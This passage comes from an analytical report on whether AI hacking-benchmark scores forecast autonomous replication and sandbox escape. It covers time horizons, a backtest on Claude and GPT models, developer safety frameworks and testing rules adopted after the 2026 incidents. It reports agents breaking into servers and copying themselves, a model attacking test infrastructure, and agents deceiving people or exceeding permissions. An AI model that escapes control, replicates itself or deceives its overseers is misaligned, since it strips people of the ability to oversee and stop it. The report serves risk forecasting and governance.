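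AISI could not say by how much, because the suite's exercises were not hard enough. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well after AISI removed its token limit. The 80% horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%. A model that hardly ever fails doesn't reach that point within the suite, so its horizon could be 15 hours or 150.

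The limit is 2.5 million tokens per exercise; AISI allows 40 times as many on its range The Last Ones. Without the limit, the strongest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon. But recent models benefit most from larger budgets, so the limit probably hides some of the acceleration and some of the ability.

A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, suggests how much a token limit can reduce a model's measured ability. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, a larger token budget raised the 50% horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time Lyptus found for the period since 2024.

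Horizons are a better guide to how fast models are improving than to how capable they are. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports that the best models in June 2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, based on five benchmarks and one attempt per task. AISI put it at over an hour by mid-2025. These horizon estimates differ by a factor of ten, but the two studies' doubling times differ much less (about 5 months and about 8).

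### Software horizons and a shared cause

METR publishes the best-known time horizons for general software work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The software and cyber series therefore partly measure the same skills, and we should expect some agreement between them.

AISI calculates from METR's results that software horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

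| Tasks | Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Peters, June 2025 | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Cyber | AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Cyber | AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Cyber | Lyptus, from The Decoder | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Mostly software | METR's data, as AISI reads them | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Mostly software | METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

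These doubling times are probably sound, at least for METR's data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and they changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress. The doubling times could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

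If anything, software horizons have grown faster than cyber horizons. The comparison slightly favours software because the latest METR estimate covers newer models, but it provides no evidence that exploitation is improving faster.

Similar growth rates suggest a shared cause, most likely training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, works best when a computer can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics for this reason. Hacking exercises are also suited to it, because a computer can check whether the agent retrieved the flag.

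Models do worse on tasks that are harder to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar divide inside AI companies. When progress was easy to check, as in finding vulnerabilities, agents there completed projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

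This divide suggests which parts of autonomy will keep pace with exploitation scores. Installing a model on a new machine is easy to check, because a tester can see whether the copy responds, so that skill should improve at about the same time as hacking. Staying hidden for weeks from people looking for the agent is harder to practise, and exploitation scores already seem to be well ahead of that skill. They have been ahead for some time, though, and forecasters can't use that lead to predict when stealth will catch up.

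### Why similar slopes don't give a lead

Suppose exploitation and replication both depend on one general ability that doubles at a steady rate, and replication needs more of it. Then:

lead = doubling time × doublings of general ability between the two thresholds

Exploitation and replication scores can grow at the same rate whether exploitation leads by a year, a month or not at all. The lead depends on how much more ability replication needs than exploitation, which growth rates don't measure.

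Comparing slopes at all is also a problem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. Time horizons partly avoid this by measuring in human hours, but going from 10 minutes to 20 may be a bigger or smaller improvement than going from 10 hours to 20. The objection applies less to warning time, which depends only on the dates when models pass two thresholds.

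AISI has tested both hacking and replication for several years. Success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60%, while success on cyber tasks for someone with up to a few years' experience rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025. Success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. Each score depends on how hard AISI made the tests, so these figures can't show which ability came first. But a forecaster watching them would have seen replication scores rise along with hacking scores.

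### A backtest on Claude and GPT models

Air and colleagues gave three generations of Claude and GPT models the same task, which allows a small test of warning time. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, broke into the target in every run. The first Claude model to replicate in most runs was Opus 4.6, released about nine months later in February 2026. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke in almost every time, and GPT-5.4, released about seven months later in March 2026, replicated in a third of runs.

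Two gaps of similar length look encouraging, but they depend heavily on what counts as being able to replicate:

| Replication rate that counts | Gap for Claude models | Gap for GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 10% | 6 months | 7 months |
| 30% | 9 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 9 months | Not reached by March 2026 |

The choice of exploitation threshold matters even more. The target was so easy that the oldest model tested from each company could already break in. Earlier models may have been able to as well, so the true gaps could be longer. A harder test can reverse the order. A forecaster waiting for a model to complete The Last Ones, as Mythos Preview did in April 2026, would have received the warning two months after Opus 4.6 was released.

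The dates are also imprecise. The tested models in each family came out three to six months apart, so a company's internal models may have had the ability for some time before it appeared in a release. Two families from companies with similar training methods are close to a single observation.

Nobody could have acted on these gaps at the time, because Air and colleagues published all the results together in May 2026. A fair test would require setting both thresholds in advance and testing each new model on exploitation and replication when it comes out.

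Even a well-measured lead may shrink as progress speeds up, which is when people would most need the time. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, a nine-month lead is about 2.1 doublings. If replication still needs that much more ability than breaking in, the lead falls to 7.7 months at METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment by METR that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Doubling the pace would cut a nine-month lead to four and a half months.

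### What exploitation adds to general capability

A forecaster without exploitation scores could have ranked Air and colleagues' models by replication rate fairly well using only their release dates. Among the six Claude and GPT models, replication rate has a rank correlation of about 0.7 with release date and about 0.3 with root access. Six models are too few for either figure to be precise.

METR's software horizons also do well on the three of these models for which this report has figures. The GPT-5 horizon comes from METR, and the other two come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

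| Model | Software horizon at 50% success | Root access | Working replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 97% | 81% |

The horizon ranks the models correctly, while root access on such an easy target barely separates them. A harder exploitation test might do as well as the horizon, but it would be worth adding only if it did better. Luo and colleagues' 19-model study gives reason to doubt that it would, because a general benchmark accounted for most of the variation in break-in success.

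Some of the skill in black-box work may not be specific to hacking. METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, have a benchmark called MirrorCode in which agents recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. METR reports that agents can complete such tasks even when a person would need weeks. The agents have to work out what a program does from its behaviour, which is also a large part of black-box exploitation, but MirrorCode involves no security weakness.

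The best evidence that exploitation scores can rise separately from other measures of autonomy comes from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

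Being ahead of the cyber trend is not the same as being unusually good at hacking for a model of its general ability. What a forecaster wants is:

cyber-specific lead = months ahead of the cyber trend − months ahead of the general trend

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. It was probably ahead of the trend in software as well, because including it in METR's data shortens AISI's estimate of the software doubling time from 4.2 months to 4. The cyber-specific part of its lead is therefore likely to be less than seven months, and the interval is wide enough that it could be quite small.

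The index also consists mostly of tests of building exploits for known flaws, so Epoch AI had to rely on indirect evidence about finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the project, so much of the rise might come from more spending on the search. In curl, a widely used program whose code other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

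An agent facing an unfamiliar system has to find a flaw before it can exploit it. The jump in Mythos Preview's scores is clearest for exploitation, which a black-box test gives less weight than finding the flaw. The model also searched for flaws in source code, so its results provide even less evidence about finding them from the outside.

Mythos Preview's lead still makes it a useful test case. If hacking skill contributes directly to replication, Mythos Preview should replicate more often than other models of similar general ability, but Air and colleagues did not test it.

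### How soon open-weight models catch up

There is better evidence that closed models are ahead of open-weight ones on cyber tests than that exploitation scores rise ahead of other measures of autonomy. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier on these tests by 4 to 7 months. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026, was four months behind on narrow tasks and nearly seven months behind on cyber ranges. The Decoder reports that the Lyptus study found a lag of 5.7 months.

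AISI warned at the time that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Open-weight models later did reproduce it. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after the release of Claude Mythos 5, and the Kimi model matched Mythos 5's results on three ranges. AISI concluded that the gap was broadly unchanged.

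The lag matters for replication because an agent built on an open-weight model doesn't have to steal its weights. Open-weight models also lack many of the safeguards that closed models have. A developer can monitor a closed model, block some users or withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An agent on hijacked machines would face different costs, but a model that is cheap to serve generally needs less computing power.

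A high exploitation score for a closed model therefore reasonably predicts that an open-weight model will have similar skill within about half a year. It is less certain that replication skill spreads on the same schedule. By early May 2026, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B had roughly matched GPT-5.4, which was only two months old, but was still far behind Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2, released four months after Opus 4.6, did well in Zhou and Freeman's trials, but those trials did not require a break-in.

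### How expert forecasts have fared

Forecasters have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench by April 2026. That was at or before the early end of the interval in the February 2025 forecast, which had centred on December 2026. AISI's staff also expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for longer than it did.

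General capability has been hard to forecast too. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest software horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. This was higher than the long-run trend, which implied slightly less than 20 hours, in case recent progress was faster. By early March, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low.

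That judgement may have been premature. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to the original median, though it had added harder tasks in the meantime, so the two figures aren't quite on the same scale. The estimate for Opus 4.6 also had a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, that interval spans 15 months of progress. Horizon estimates this imprecise cannot show that one ability leads another by seven or nine months, the gaps in the backtest.

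*METR time horizons now 10x year*, written after METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. There was no sign of this by November 2026, as a doubling time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth per year. The slowdown could still come in 2027.

These forecasts concern hacking or software. Zhou and Freeman's estimate for small models is one of the few forecasts about replication. It runs to the end of 2026, so researchers will soon be able to check it.

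## How developers and evaluators use exploitation results

AI developers have to decide what to do about models with strong hacking skills before anyone knows how well those skills forecast replication or escape. The leading companies publish safety frameworks that set out how they will respond when a model reaches a certain level of ability. These frameworks record what the companies' own experts think exploitation skill indicates, but they also reflect commercial interests, since a company that sets a threshold has to pay for acting on it.

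### Where exploitation skill counts

OpenAI treats exploitation skill as both a misuse risk and evidence about autonomy. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber ability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Neither definition depends on whether the model has the target's source code.

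The High level for cyber capability is linked to autonomy risk because it requires OpenAI to protect itself against the model's own misaligned actions before using the model widely inside the company. OpenAI reasons that a model that can get past a sandbox and act alone for long periods might undermine the company's control over every other risk. The High levels for biological and chemical weapons and for AI self-improvement don't require these safeguards on their own. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate concern about where OpenAI set its thresholds, especially the cyber one. If that threshold is too high, the safeguards against misalignment will also come too late.

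Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats cyber skill as a misuse risk. It covers misalignment separately, through a level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances). A model that reaches the cyber level needs deployment safeguards only if it is released externally. A model that was good at exploitation but poor at stealth could therefore work inside the company without those safeguards, although Google DeepMind says it may take stricter measures based on other considerations. This looks like a gap, given that agents attacked real organisations during tests in 2026.

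Google DeepMind's framework also comes closest to building in advance warning. The company sets "alert thresholds" to flag models that might reach a critical level before their next full assessment, and it may test more often if progress speeds up. One criticism in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

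Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for hacking. Version 3.0 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for AI systems with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Anthropic's online version history (2026) lists three later updates, up to May, none of which added one for hacking. Exploitation skill could still affect Anthropic's judgement about the sabotage threshold, which covers systems with extensive access and some capacity to act autonomously and covertly.

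| Developer | Threshold | What reaching it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High cyber ability | Stronger security, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI | Critical cyber ability | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Critical cyber ability | Safeguards before external release, and adequate protection for the weights |
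| Google DeepMind | Stealth and situational awareness | Safeguards before external release or high-risk internal use, unless the model is very unlikely to have harmful inclinations, and adequate security |
| Anthropic | Opportunities for high-stakes sabotage | Published risk reports on the models' abilities and inclinations and on the company's monitoring |

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, although no threshold in the company's policy required the restriction.

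### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's model Astra is the best example so far of exploitation results changing what a developer does. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) reported that the company's score on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach the High level, and in February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High.

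Six months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the rating. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. The best model publicly available in May had reached the final stage for only one of the benchmark's 41 flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by human experts, Astra also built working exploit chains against a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. The browser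 chain got out of the browser's sandbox, so this exploitation test directly measured part of the ability to escape.

The framework called for halting development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI delayed its largest training run until 28 August but continued smaller-scale work.

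In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. But the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and by then OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might be at Critical. Either the six months between High and Critical were too short to prepare, or OpenAI did not use them fully.

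OpenAI justified the release with evidence about Astra's inclinations and safeguards. In simulations based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with prohibited hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

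OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, and earlier results from other models show that such behaviour depends heavily on the situation. Even so, OpenAI's results fit the pattern in Anthropic's simulations, where a more skilled model can be less inclined to attack. OpenAI's decision also shows that, under such a framework, a high exploitation score can lead to extra work on safeguards but cannot be used to determine whether those safeguards are good enough.

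### How replication lost its threshold

Autonomous replication used to be more prominent in these frameworks. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic downgraded it, and the companies' documents largely confirm this.

OpenAI previously tracked replication as part of a broader category called "Model Autonomy", which it split up in 2025. AI self-improvement remained a tracked risk, while autonomous replication and long-range autonomy became research categories, which have no thresholds of their own. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It judged that the threat models for replication were not yet mature enough for tracking.

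Anthropic's original policy made replication a trigger for ASL-3, a set of stronger security and deployment safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the trigger into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. The company said it had chosen replication partly to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered required ASL-3.

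As Air and colleagues report, Version 3.0 has no replication threshold. But that version also stopped tying future thresholds to fixed lists of safeguards, so the changes were not limited to replication.

Air and colleagues reply to the developers mainly with empirical evidence. In their experiment, replication rates rose steeply across successive Claude and GPT models, after both companies had downgraded the risk. They also note that METR had already described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct threat in 2024. The experiments make it hard to argue that replication can't be measured, and the difficulty of disabling every copy suggests that replication could be hard to remedy.

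OpenAI's argument about severity is stronger. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A copy of a model running on a stolen server would not by itself cause harm on that scale. However, this is a better argument against halting development than against testing for replication and publishing the results.

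OpenAI's research category includes replication only when it does not rely on abilities OpenAI tracks elsewhere, such as hacking. An agent that broke into a server and copied itself there, as in Air and colleagues' experiment, would fall mainly under the cyber category. OpenAI is in effect using exploitation skill as its warning sign for this kind of replication.

The dates suggest that OpenAI's High rating gave little warning of replication. OpenAI deployed its first High-rated model in February 2026, and GPT-5.4, the first OpenAI model to replicate in Air and colleagues' tests, came out in March. The lead is about two months longer if counted from OpenAI's precautionary planning in December. Air and colleagues did not test the February model, which may already have been able to replicate, in which case the rating would have given no lead.

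OpenAI has since restored some of the missing coverage in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework has separate tiers for cyber offence and loss of control. The examples for the highest loss-of-control tier include acquiring resources and expanding capacity against active countermeasures, which an agent would need for sustained replication. But OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

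### How METR weighs hacking ability

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* uses hacking ability as one piece of evidence among many. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. Access to internal models lets evaluators cover models that a company never releases, which matters because an unreleased model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack.

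METR judged what the agents could do using six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, information from the companies and public evidence of real-world performance. One of the open-ended tasks was to hack METR's infrastructure. METR's June progress report gives no separate result for that task, but it lists finding vulnerabilities among the agents' strengths and describes their strategy and stealth as weaker.

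Those weaknesses largely explain why METR thought the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. Someone who looked only at the agents' skill at finding vulnerabilities would probably have overestimated the danger.

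On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It put little weight on benchmarks of propensity and preferred evidence from real incidents and from how companies train their models.

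The companies had some influence over the process. Each could have withdrawn without public notice until it approved the release of its information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months and planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models had been low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

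This makes measuring capability more important. A more capable model might still be safe if good alignment or strong safeguards were keeping the risk low, but an argument based on inability fails once a model gains the missing ability, and the company needs to know when that happens. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, software time horizons grow about 3.2-fold in six months (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2), so the evidence in one report may be badly out of date before the next. Anthropic's policy reduces this problem by requiring additional updates for significantly more capable public models and for some internal ones.

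Exploitation scores may not be the right measurements. If models still have the limits METR found in the spring, evaluators should watch most closely for improvements in stealth, strategy and staying in operation. Exploitation tests measure little of this, and a model could reach the maximum score on them while still having those limits.

### False alarms and missed warnings

A false alarm leads to unnecessary precautions, which can use up a developer's computing power and hinder defenders. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and it acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

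Delay especially hurts defenders because open-weight models catch up. AISI estimated that these models were four to seven months behind on cyber tests. With that gap, a two-month delay would have taken up 29% to 50% of the time in which defenders could have had the better tools.

A missed warning leaves too little time to secure systems, which can take months. In early April 2026, Anthropic made security its main priority, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new features. Anthropic reports that most teams had met their targets by early summer, two or three months later, so a warning of a few weeks would not have been enough for this work. The effort also did not cover the evaluations run by outside testers, where the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July had taken place.

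The two costs determine how sure a developer needs to be before it acts. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed warning and *p* the chance that the model is dangerous. If precautions work, they are worth taking when:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a missed warning is five times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the chance that a model is dangerous is above 16.7%. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 4.8%. The table applies these thresholds to the invented selective test from earlier. A model counts as dangerous there if it can replicate.

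| What the developer knows | Chance that the model can replicate | Act if a missed warning costs 5 times as much? | Act if it costs 20 times as much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test result | 10% | No | Yes |
| The model passed | 31% | Yes | Yes |
| The model failed a well-run test | 2.7% | No | No |
| The model failed a poorly run test | 7.6% | No | Yes |

If a missed warning is five times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should take precautions only when the model passes the exploitation test. If it is 20 times as bad, the developer should take precautions even without a test, and only a failure on a well-run test would justify dropping them. So the more a developer fears a missed warning, the more it needs exploitation tests to show that a model is safe. The tests do this badly, because a model can fail them and still replicate by another route.

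False alarms matter less when the response to them takes little effort. Anthropic's old replication checkpoint led mainly to more testing, so reaching it too early would have done little harm. A critic in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* similarly notes that the Low and Medium levels OpenAI dropped had triggered little action but helped people compare models on a graded scale. An exploitation score is probably strong enough evidence to justify a replication test, even when it is too weak to justify delaying a release.

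### What changed after the 2026 incidents

The incidents have changed how developers test models more than they have changed thresholds. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them with new rules for testers. Sandboxes should have no internet access by default, and testers should confirm that every task is solvable. They should also state limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", because telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't help if that is false.

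Under another of the new rules, testers should have the model try to escape the sandbox before an evaluation, under close supervision and without internet access. The purpose is to find weaknesses in the sandbox, but the results could also help forecasters. If testers used the same sandbox for many models and published the success rates, researchers could finally check how well exploitation scores predict the ability to escape.

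OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, and its strictest controls apply to Astra and all cyber-related work. It also plans to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. AISI, a public body, tightened internet access in its own tests.

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. None of these reports describes a new test or threshold. Since August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up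 to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) reports that the state considers the Hugging Face attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case may therefore examine what OpenAI should have learned from its earlier tests.

Some lawyers argue that a research exemption in the AI Act covers AI companies' internal testing. If they are right, EU rules on general-purpose models would not apply to the kind of test in which OpenAI's agents broke out. OpenAI's governance framework, which is also its public safety summary under the EU's code of practice, covers externally deployed models but includes internal ones only in some cases.
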